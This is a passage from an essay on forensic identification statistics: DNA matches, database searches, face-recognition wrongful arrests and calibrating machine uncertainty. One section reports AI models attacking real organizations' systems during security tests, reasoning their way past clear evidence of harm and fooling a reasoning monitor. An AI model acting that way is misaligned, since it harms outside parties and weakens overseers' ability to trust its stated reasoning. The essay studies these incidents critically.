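The random match probability applies to unrelated people, but Brown had four brothers. Two of them lived in the same trailer park, one across the street from the victim. The analyst testified that a brother would have a 1 in 6,500 chance of sharing Brown's profile, and that having two brothers didn't change the figure.

Both statements were wrong. If the parents' four variants at a locus are all different, a second child has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the same pair as the first. The chance of matching at all five loci tested is then (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A match is more likely if the parents share variants. Mueller estimated the chance of a match at 1 in 263 for one brother, 1 in 132 for at least one of two brothers, and 1 in 66 for at least one of four. The US Supreme Court preferred the figure for two brothers, since the other two lived in Utah. It added that the two nearby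 had been sober and had gone to bed early on the night of the crime.

Even a small suspicion of a relative can outweigh a tiny random match probability. Suppose that, if Brown was not the source, there was a 1 percent chance that one particular brother was. The probability of a match with Brown is then 0.99 × 1/3,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/263, or about 1 in 26,000. The brother accounts for nearly all of that probability. The effect is greater with an identical twin, who is certain to match. Kaye calculates that a 0.1 percent chance that a twin was responsible would raise the probability of a match to about 1 in 1,000.

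### Does a database search weaken a match?

Statisticians have argued for decades about what to tell a jury after a cold hit. In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, argued that a database search weakens a match as evidence, because it tests thousands of people instead of one suspect and some may match by chance. If 1 person in 10,000 has a profile, a search of 1,000 innocent people has about a 10 percent chance of finding a match. The committee wanted police to use the hit only as grounds for testing the suspect at additional loci, and wanted the jury to hear only the match probability for those loci.

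The council's second report, the National Academies' *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), confirmed that the science was valid and was less strict about database searches. It allowed the match found in the search as evidence, but said experts should multiply the random match probability by the number of people in the database. It used coin tosses to explain why. We might suspect that 20 coins are biased if they all land heads, which has a probability of about one in a million, but one such result is no surprise if someone has repeated the experiment a million times.

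The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly disagreed. Donnelly later made the case with the law professor Richard Friedman in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (1999), which argues that both committees answered the wrong question. The question at trial is whether this defendant is the source, not whether someone in the database is. The search also rules out the people who didn't match, which makes the defendant slightly more likely to be the source. In Donnelly and Friedman's version of the coin example, someone drops a biased coin into a piggy bank, and you take out a handful of coins and toss each one 20 times. One lands heads every time and the others about half the time. The other coins' normal results are no reason to trust the 20 heads less.

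Suppose a million people could have left a sample, all equally likely, and 100,000 of them are in a database. The random match probability is 1 in 10 million, and the search finds exactly one match. About 900,000 people remain untested, and the expected number of matches among them is 0.09. The odds that the man who matched is the source are therefore 1 to 0.09, or about 11 to 1. If the police had tested only him, 999,999 people would remain untested and the odds would be about 10 to 1, so the search makes the case against him slightly stronger.

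The 1996 committee's approach multiplies the match probability by the size of the database, which turns 1 in 10 million into 1 in 100 and gives a likelihood ratio of 100. But this ratio applies to the hypothesis that the source is somebody in the database, which has prior odds of 1 to 9. The posterior odds are therefore 100 to 9, again about 11 to 1.

So the two sides can reach the same answer if each combines its likelihood ratio with the right prior odds. Jurors go wrong when they combine a ratio with the wrong prior odds. If they hear "1 in 100" and also reason that the defendant was only one of a million possible suspects, they count the search against the prosecution twice and get odds of 1 to 10,000. They commit the prosecutor's fallacy if they hear "1 in 10 million" and forget the million possible suspects.

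I think Donnelly and Friedman have the stronger argument, if only because of very large databases. If a database contained everyone who could have left the sample, a single match would identify the source (assuming accurate testing), as the 1996 committee admitted. Yet under the committee's correction, the match would become weaker evidence with every name added.

 

Courts have mostly let prosecutors present the unadjusted figure. Kaye (2009), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, agrees with that outcome but criticizes the judges for avoiding the statistical dispute.

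The arithmetic on both sides assumes the laboratory makes no mistakes. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would wrongly match this particular man, the odds of 11 to 1 in his case become roughly 1 to 100.

### Coincidences between pairs

A search in Arizona seemed to show that DNA profiles are much less distinctive than experts claimed. The state's Department of Public Safety compared about 65,000 thirteen-locus profiles with one another and found 122 pairs of people who matched at nine loci, 20 pairs at ten, and one pair at twelve. But Bruce Weir's estimate of 1 in 200 trillion for a match at all thirteen loci implies that two unrelated people should match at any one locus about 1 time in 12.6, and at nine specified loci about 1 time in 8 billion.

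Arizona's matches are much less surprising once we count the comparisons. A database of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 65,000 people make about 2.1 billion pairs. Each pair can match at nine of thirteen loci in 715 ways. Using Weir's figure, we should expect about 136 pairs that match at exactly nine loci, close to the 122 that Arizona found.

The same calculation predicts about five pairs matching at ten loci, but Arizona found 20. It gives only a 1 in 600 chance of a pair matching at twelve. The calculation is crude because some loci vary more than others, but coincidence between strangers is still a poor explanation for the twelve-locus pair. A better explanation is that the two are close relatives, since brothers match at a given locus at least a quarter of the time. The same person might also be in the database twice, with a typing error in one entry.

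A police search compares only one crime sample with each person on file. With a random match probability of one in a billion, a search of 65,000 innocent people has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of a coincidental hit, while comparing every pair of profiles in the same database should produce about two matches. The Arizona result therefore refutes the idea that a one-in-a-billion profile must be unique, but not the random match probability itself. Koehler calculated that, with 5.5 billion other people on earth, there was a 99.6 percent chance that at least one of them shared such a profile.

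### Does a general error rate apply to a particular case?

Donnelly and Friedman accept that jurors should consider laboratory error, but they object to using a general rate. The relevant figure is the chance of an error that would produce a false match in the case at hand, and this varies widely. They illustrate why a similar distinction matters with a lottery that has a million tickets and an announcer who misreads the winning number 1 time in 100. If ticket 482,113 is announced, its owner can be 99 percent sure of having won, even though the ticket had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. A mistaken announcer could have read out any of the other losing numbers, so the chance of wrongly announcing this one is about 1 in 100 million.

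If an analyst misreads a profile at random, the result will almost never match anyone in the database, so a laboratory could make many such errors without implicating anyone. This is a good objection to careless use of the formula. Donnelly and Friedman add that false matches should be rarer in database cases, because laboratories usually process the crime sample and the suspect's sample at different times, and often in different places.

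But contamination produces the profile of someone whose DNA is already in the laboratory, and that person may well be in the database. Scott's saliva and the Manchester swab went through the same machine within days of each other. A textbook by Buckleton, Bright and Taylor (2018), which Probably? discusses, has a formula that can accommodate both kinds of error by separating the chance that an error occurs from the chance that it leads to a reported match. The second probability is close to zero for a random misreading and close to one for contamination with the suspect's own DNA.

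The 1996 committee went further than Donnelly and Friedman and called any calculation that combines error rates with match probabilities "inappropriate". It argued that the question is whether the laboratory made a critical error in the particular case. Koehler replies that the same reasoning would lead us to expect nearly all newlyweds to stay married, since every couple can give reasons why the divorce rate doesn't apply to them. Any laboratory can mention its experienced analyst or its clean samples, but not every laboratory can be better than average, and one that claims to be should have data to support it.

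Koehler's reply justifies starting from the general rate and then adjusting it for the case. The figure would be lower if two laboratories handled the samples separately, and much higher if a blank sample gave a strong profile, as in Scott's case. When nobody knows the right figure, an expert can still show how the conclusion changes across a plausible range. For a cold hit with prior odds of 1:1000, the false positive probability would have to be no higher than about 1 in 100,000 for anyone to be 99 percent sure of the source.

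### Why not just test again?

The 1996 committee's preferred protection against error was a second test, which might clear an innocent suspect in a way that an average error rate can't. If two tests are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of falsely matching an innocent person, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. For a cold hit with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that the identification is correct, one matching test would raise the odds to 1 to 10, and a second would raise them to 10 to 1.

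Two tests of the same evidence are rarely independent, as the second match to Scott showed, and sometimes the first test uses up the sample. Suppose the false positive probability is 1 in 1,000, and one in five of those errors happens before the laboratory divides the sample. Every portion then carries the error, so retesting cannot find these early errors, which have a probability of 1 in 5,000. Even if retesting catches all the others, the likelihood ratio rises from 1,000 to 5,000, which is a useful gain but still far below a billion, by a factor of 200,000. Testing more loci, as the 1992 committee wanted after a database hit, protects against coincidental matches but not against contamination.

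## Do autonomous systems make the same kinds of error?

The DNA errors came mainly from coincidence, contamination, switched samples and misread data. Automated systems have made documented errors of all these kinds except switching one record for another. In most of these cases, a program produced a match or an alert and a detective, a school principal or a missile crew acted on it, so the blame is shared in proportions that vary from case to case.

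### A search always finds someone

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran images of the man through a face recognition program and reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Robert Dillon, a crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon spent a night in jail after a deputy arrested him at his home in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

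Dillon is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the case, which no court has yet tested, but it quotes the 93 percent figure from the investigating officer's notes and the warrant.

That figure was a match score. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also describes it as a similarity score, and names the system the sheriff's office uses as FACES. The sheriff's office in another Florida county, Pinellas, runs FACES, which held more than 38.5 million photos in 2022. If the man from the McDonald's was not in the database, every candidate the search returned was wrong, including the one ranked first.

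If only one in a million photos of other people scored as high as Dillon's did, a search of 38.5 million photos would turn up about 38 of them. Even if the real culprit was on file and scored as high, the chance that any one of these candidates was the right man would be about 1 in 40. Nobody has published the real rate for images like these, and it may have been much higher. According to the complaint, the sergeant didn't tell the investigating officer how many candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

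Raymond Easton, the disabled man whose DNA matched a sample from a burglary in Bolton, was also a coincidental match from a database. But his match came with stated odds of 1 in 37 million, which a statistician could compare with the population of Britain and see were too weak to identify one person. Dillon's lawyers had no way to check the 93 percent figure.

The officer had other evidence to check. The restaurant's manager had called the man a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that the officer left all of this out of the warrant application. It also alleges that he never asked McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, although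 the man had apparently ordered by phone, and that nobody showed the girl any photos.

The police did seek confirmation in one way, by showing the manager six photos, and she wrote that she was completely sure about Dillon's. According to the complaint, this merely repeated the program's mistake. The program had picked Dillon because he looked like the culprit, and the police had picked the other five because they looked like Dillon, so he was likely to be the closest to the man she remembered. Joseph McNeil's three DNA matches in Philadelphia had the same weakness, since they all depended on one mislabeled reference sample. I would not go quite that far, because the manager could have said that none of the six was the man. Her choice was some evidence, but much weaker than if the police had found Dillon in another way.

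Most of the fault in this case lies with people. The program returned a similar face, as designed, and the trouble began when a sergeant passed on its score as a "match". If the program displayed the score as a percentage, its designers deserve some of the blame. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office supplied the 93 percent figure, has said much the same about face recognition in general. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) quotes him on what he would do if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause: "I would probably kick you out of my office".

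It was also involved in the case of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, who went to jail over a car theft in Jacksonville after another face recognition match. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) puts his time in custody at more than 50 days, and the Dillon complaint puts it at nearly three months. The complaint counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face recognition result, and in more than half of them a witness then picked the wrong person from a set of photos. The ACLU of Georgia lists cases from Detroit, Reno, Phoenix, New York and Orlando, among other places. As with the DNA exonerations, these are only the errors that somebody discovered, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches the police ran.

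### The wrong photo

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photo from the fake ID through their own face recognition software. The software pointed to a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

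West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos too (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it.

This is the closest parallel to Adam Scott's case, in which the laboratory correctly read a profile that had reached the victim's swab by way of a used plastic tray. The public record does not settle whose face was on the fake ID. The software made no mistake if the face was Lipps's own, perhaps copied from the internet, but there was also a false match if it was another woman's. Either way, the search could only provide information about the photo on the card, and the police needed to know who had stood at the bank counter.

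US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where a court set a bond of $100,000 that she could not pay. She got out on Christmas Eve, after more than five months, when her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog. The face match may not explain all of her time in jail, because Tennessee authorities were also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case while she was held there, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

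Lipps's bank records and the surveillance footage both existed before her arrest. Her lawsuit claims that the woman on video differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos, and that the Fargo detective who asked for the warrant didn't disclose that the match came from the ID. Coverage of the suit doesn't mention a match score, but even a score of 99.9 would hardly have mattered, because it would have measured how much Lipps looked like the photo on the ID.

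The two police departments had the same lead from the software. West Fargo said it didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone and took no further action, while Fargo sought a warrant and a woman went to jail. This is fairly good evidence that the main failure was human, since the same output led to harm in only one department.

Fargo's first response dealt mostly with who may run a search. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that the temporary rules required a commander's approval, limited searches to state and federal systems, and banned using other departments' software. None of the five rules required detectives to find out which photo had been used in the search, although Zibolski promised training on submissions and results. The department has since adopted a formal policy, and its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation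 that the original investigation "could have been more complete". Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. In Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026), her lawyer says that the authorities dismissed the charges but have never stated that she had no part in the crime.

### Switched records

In Las Vegas, a technician put two cousins' DNA in each other's vials, and the wrong cousin went to prison. The equivalent in face recognition would be a photo filed under someone else's name. Even a program that matched faces perfectly would then report the wrong person.

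The best-known wrongful arrests do not seem to include such a case. The closest is the Fargo detectives' mistake about which photo West Fargo had searched, but no records were swapped. I don't find this very reassuring. Clerks make mistakes and some people lie about their names, so some entries in large photo databases are presumably wrong, and repeating a search would return the same wrong name. Such an error could go unnoticed for years, as the Las Vegas switch did for nine.

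### When officials call a match definitive

Officers of two US immigration agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app returns a name, personal details and whether the person is under a deportation order. According to news reports, ICE treats the result as final.

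The main evidence is a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Common Dreams, he said ICE officials had told his side that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. His statement is good evidence that ICE defended the app to Congress in these terms. But it is a politician's account of what officials said, and it describes what officers *may* do, so it doesn't show that ICE gave them a written order to trust the app.

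In September 2025, a group of senators asked ICE whether it had tested the app's accuracy, particularly on blurry or badly lit images, and whether it kept count of wrong identifications. ICE had not replied by early November, according to a second letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2025).

Calling a match "definitive" amounts to giving it a posterior probability of 100 percent, regardless of the score or the prior odds. I think the part about birth certificates is worse, because a birth certificate is also evidence and should lower the odds that its holder is an alien. An officer who ignores it in effect gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, as if aliens were as likely as citizens to have an American birth certificate.

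404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites testimony by a CBP official that the app returned two different names, both incorrect, for a woman officers had detained in a raid in Oregon. The senators also mention a US citizen who spent 30 hours in a county jail in April 2025 because of an incorrect "biometric confirmation" of his identity, though they don't tie that case to Mobile Fortify.

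If the officials' description is accurate, the agency is more at fault in such cases than the officer, because an officer who disregarded a genuine birth certificate would be acting within the rules. More people may also end up making these decisions. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal plan to give a similar app, backed by a database of hundreds of millions of images, to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies.

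### A snack bag and two aircraft

Some systems only classify objects, but their errors resemble the misreadings of DNA mixtures, in which the evidence fitted several explanations and the analyst settled on one.

In October 2025 an AI gun detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crumpled bag of Doritos. The school district's safety staff looked at the image and canceled the alert, but the principal didn't notice the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him, and found no weapon.

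The system's maker, Omnilert, said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose is to show a human a possible weapon quickly. This defense has some merit. A detector that must not miss a real gun will flag many harmless objects, and since guns in schools are rare, most alerts will be false even if the detector is good, just as most of the flags in the railway station were. But when false alerts are expected, a cancellation must reliably reach everyone who has seen the alert. In this case, people corrected the software's mistake, but the correction did not reach everyone.

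The Patriot, an American air defense system, mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British military board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge and identified the aircraft as friendly, was probably not working. The battery was also operating without its full communications equipment, so it lacked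 the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The prior odds that an object was a missile were very low. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If a "missile" label had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which would be impressive for a radar, it would raise odds of 1 to 4,000 only to 1 to 4, and the object would still probably be a friendly aircraft. This calculation is crude, since most flights never came near a Patriot battery and a crew can also see an object's speed and course. Still, it suggests that the crews needed far stronger evidence than they had.

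It is hard to blame the Tornado's loss mainly on the crew. They accepted a wrong classification, but other people had written the broad criteria, deployed the battery without its full equipment and trained the crew to trust the computer.

### Agents that took real systems for simulated ones

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. It later found a fourth. In each test, the model was given a fictional target to break into and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

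The models therefore started from a false belief, much as the Fargo detectives did, although the models had been given theirs rather than assuming it themselves. In one incident, the fictional target also happened to have the same name as a real company. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, it found the real company online and attacked it. Anthropic's later assessment concludes that the model recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. A shared name is weak evidence of identity, roughly like a DNA match at a single locus, and the model almost never tried to test its assumption.

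Claude Mythos 5 made a different misjudgment. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was dealing with the real internet. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), took this reasoning more or less at face value and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Anthropic revised that view in September and now regards the behavior as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

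One of its experiments resembles the study of Kerry Robinson's DNA evidence, in which 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case mostly disagreed with the original ones. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In one way this is better evidence of bias than the DNA study, because the copies were the same model and could not differ in skill or training. But the missing context included the statement that there was no internet access, and it was reasonable for a model given that statement to put some weight on it.

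Anthropic also reran the incident from various points with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The DNA cases offer no good parallel to this. A mistaken belief that the systems weren't real can't fully explain the model's actions if it acted much the same way when it was less sure. Other tests weakly suggested that its written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. If so, those statements aren't a reliable measure of the model's confidence.

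Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behavior. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Like the photo lineup in Dillon's case, the monitor was not independent of the evidence it was supposed to check.

People left the connection open, and nobody had told the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, which is probably true but doesn't excuse the models. The Las Vegas sheriff called the switched vials a human error and not a scientific one, a distinction that Anthropic also made at first and then gave up. Calling the incidents an operational failure did not reduce the harm to the organizations whose systems the models entered.

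### Where the comparison fails

A laboratory can often retest a stored sample, and in the DNA cases most of the checking that worked came after the arrest or the conviction. Second tests freed Scott, Josiah Sutton and Timothy Durham, in Sutton's case after more than four years. Photos can also be checked later. Zibolski sent the Fargo surveillance images to a state database as soon as he learned that nobody had searched them, although Lipps had been out of jail for three months by then. With a weapon, any check has to come before the shot. The board of inquiry worked out what had gone wrong with the Patriot too late to help the two men in the Tornado, though its work may have protected later crews.

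Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. The 17 analysts who looked at the Robinson data disagreed, and their disagreement was a warning. If 17 police departments run the same program on the same photo, they will get the same candidate, and their agreement will add no evidence that the candidate is the right person. In the incident with the similarly named company, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same wrong target.

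DNA errors can also have a shared source. Many laboratories use the same software for mixtures, and contaminated swabs from a single factory created the Phantom of Heilbronn across several years of police work. And copies of a language model do not always behave alike. In another of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model realized that its target was real and stopped, but when the company reran the episode, the model continued in most of the reruns. A developer can, however, correct a shared weakness everywhere at once. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30 percent is still high, and the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation.

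Deliberate deception is rare in DNA work, and the prisoner in Milwaukee who smuggled out his semen was an exception. Face recognition is often used on people who have an obvious reason to hide who they are. The woman in Fargo misled two police departments with a card that she probably meant only for bank tellers. Deception matters even more in war, where an enemy who knows how a system identifies aircraft can try to make his own look friendly or somebody else's look hostile. An error rate measured on cooperative subjects is little help in predicting how often a system will be deceived, because an opponent looks for inputs that the system gets wrong and repeats them.

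The most important difference for stating confidence is that faces have no equivalent of the population frequencies behind a random match probability. The numbers in a face template don't correspond to separate inherited features that anyone could count in a population, so no one can calculate how many people would resemble the man at the McDonald's as closely as Dillon did. A tester can only measure how often photos of different people score above a given threshold, and the result holds for photos like those in the test. Tests on good portraits reveal little about how a system will perform on a shadowed face in a photo of a computer screen, which is what the ACLU believes the sergeant searched with. Engineers call this kind of difference between test conditions and conditions of use distribution shift.

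This puts face recognition at less of a disadvantage than it might seem. In a DNA case, the laboratory's error rate usually matters more than the random match probability, and laboratories know that rate only from the mistakes they happen to find. Testers can run a face recognition program on millions of pairs of photos for which they already know the right answer, a scale no DNA laboratory's test has ever reached. But these tests don't cover mistakes in choosing which photo to search, like Fargo's. If the fake ID carried Lipps's own picture, even a program with no false matches would have led the police to her.

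## How should a system express its uncertainty about an identity?

The "93% match" that led to Robert Dillon's arrest was a match score. Almost any other way of reporting the search would have been more useful to the detective. A system can instead report the probability that the identification is right, a likelihood ratio, a short list of candidates, or a range of probabilities. It can also report "none of these" or "cannot tell".

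### From a score to a probability

A raw score only ranks candidates. If Dillon scored 93 and another man scored 88, a detective knows whom to look at first, but not whether to arrest either man. The score is more informative if a tester has measured the false positive probability at that score.

That measurement is difficult because the test pairs are not independent. With one photo each of 1,000 people, a tester can form 499,500 pairs of different people, but each person appears in 999 of them, so one person who resembles many others can distort the result. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, tested the usual ways of setting a threshold on products, landmarks, birds and cars, but not on faces. One common method let through up to 2.87 times the intended rate of false matches. Another was supposed to keep the rate under its limit in 95 percent of calibrations, but in the worst setting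 it failed in 55 percent of them.

Engineers get a probability by fitting a formula to examples with known answers. For a one-to-one check, a standard choice is Platt scaling, which converts a score $z$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, using the $a$ and $b$ that best fit the examples. When a neural network chooses among several people, it gives each one a raw number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers look like probabilities but don't necessarily match how often the network is right.

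Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were usually overconfident, and that larger networks tended to be worse. Their explanation is that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

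$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for person $k$ and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. Suppose a network gives three people logits of 5, 3 and 1.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Bea | 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Cara | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Ana stays first at any temperature, so changing $T$ affects the network's confidence but not the number of mistakes it makes. To choose $T$, engineers use photos that the network hasn't trained on. The penalty for each photo is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right person, and engineers keep the $T$ with the lowest total penalty. Suppose ten such photos all produce the logits above, and the right answer is Ana seven times and Bea three times. The total penalty is 7.43 at $T=1$ and 7.08 at $T=2$, so $T=2$ fits better.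 If the right answer had been Ana nine times, $T=1$ would have fit better.

Temperature scaling can work well even though it adjusts only one number. For one 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the gap to 25.5 points because it fitted the quirks of a small calibration set.

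However, the same temperature applies to every photo, so it corrects the network's confidence on average and may still leave it overconfident about blurry photos. Guo and Pleiss's team also assumed that the calibration photos and the later ones come from the same source, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites tests in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when conditions changed.

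### A list that contains the right person

Conformal prediction replaces the single best guess with a set of candidates designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method that works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose an office door has a camera that recognizes staff, and the engineer wants it to give a set of names that includes the right person 80 percent of the time.

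1. She takes nine photos that the system hasn't trained on and notes the probability it gave to the right person in each: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
2. She subtracts each from 1, which gives error scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. With $n$ photos and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, she picks the error score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
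4. For each new photo, she lists everyone whose error score is at most 0.70, which means everyone with a probability of at least 0.30.

If a dim photo gives Ana 0.45, Bea 0.35, Cara 0.15 and Dina 0.05, the set is Ana and Bea. If a clear photo gives Ana 0.92, the set is Ana alone.

If the new photo is the same kind of photo as the other nine, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. The set leaves out the right person only if the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. This guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are nonsense, though the sets will then be too long to be useful.

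The argument fails under distribution shift, for example if the nine photos were taken in daylight and the new one at night.

High guarantees also need a lot of data. For a 95 percent guarantee, the engineer would have to use the tenth score, but she has only nine, so the only safe set is the whole staff. A guarantee of 99.9 percent needs at least 999 calibration photos, and a failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

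A program that acts whenever the set contains only one name can be wrong more often than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose that 90 of 100 sets contain the right person, and that 40 of the 100 have several names. If all 40 contain the right person, the ten failures are all among the 60 single-name sets, which are then right only 83 percent of the time. The 90 percent is also an average over all photos, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to fall below the target for difficult groups and exceed it for easy ones.

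### "None of these"

Neither temperature scaling nor basic conformal prediction allows for a person who isn't on the list. Softmax divides all the probability among the listed people, and even an infinite temperature would only spread it evenly among them.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that if half of the new photos are of people the system has never seen, a set meant to contain the right person 90 percent of the time can do so at most 50 percent of the time. The paper proposes adding a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for anyone the system has never seen.

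Whether the set needs the joker depends on how many people appear exactly once in the data. If there are many, the next photo may well show somebody new. For example, if there are 999 photos and 199 people appear in just one each, the method estimates the chance of a new face at (199 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 20 percent. If the engineer accepts only a 5 percent risk of wrongly leaving out the joker, the set includes it.

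The photo itself can lower this figure. A second program rates how closely each photo resembles those of people who appear repeatedly. If only 19 of the 199 people who appear once score at least as high as the new face, the figure falls to (19 + 1)/1,000, or 2 percent, and the system can leave out the joker.

Xie and colleagues tested this on photos of 2,000 celebrities with a target of 80 percent. The ordinary method missed the target when there were few reference photos, because many people in the test had no reference photo. The version with the joker always met the target, and used the joker less often as the number of reference photos grew. But the method assumes that strangers appear at the same rate in use as in the data, and police have little idea how often a culprit is missing from their database. The best-performing version also has no exact guarantee for a limited amount of data.

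Developers can also train a system to reject strangers. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes training rounds in which some people in the search photos are missing from the database, and the system is penalized for matching them to anyone.

### "Cannot tell", and a range

A system should distinguish "none of these" from "cannot tell". The first means that the person is not among the candidates, and the second means that the evidence is not enough to decide. DNA laboratories have long made the same distinction between an exclusion and an inconclusive result. Some of the analysts who re-examined Kerry Robinson's case excluded him and others called the data inconclusive. Only an exclusion clears a suspect. A detective told "none of these" should stop searching that database, but one told "cannot tell" might get an answer from a better photo.

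A system can be built to request better data when it is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a program classify the movements of logistics workers from body-worn sensors, some of them deliberately degraded. The program could accept its own result, request new data from one sensor, or hand the decision over. These options cut the rate of unsafe acceptances from 33.0 to 13.8 percent. That rate is still high, and classifying movements is easier to check than naming a person.

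A system that has no way to answer "cannot tell" can only express its uncertainty through its other answers. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) studies a model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. The paper's test set, Sys1Cal-v1, has 365 true-or-false questions for which the correct probability is known exactly, for example because the question gives the number of objects of each kind in a collection.

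Jev's answers depended on the format of the question. It was off by 0.08 on average when it had to give a probability for a statement, and by 0.24 when it had to divide its probability between "True" and "False". According to Porcedda, Jev behaves as if it had a third, hidden option, "uncertain". The two-option format removes that option and scales up the probabilities of the other two until they add up to 1.

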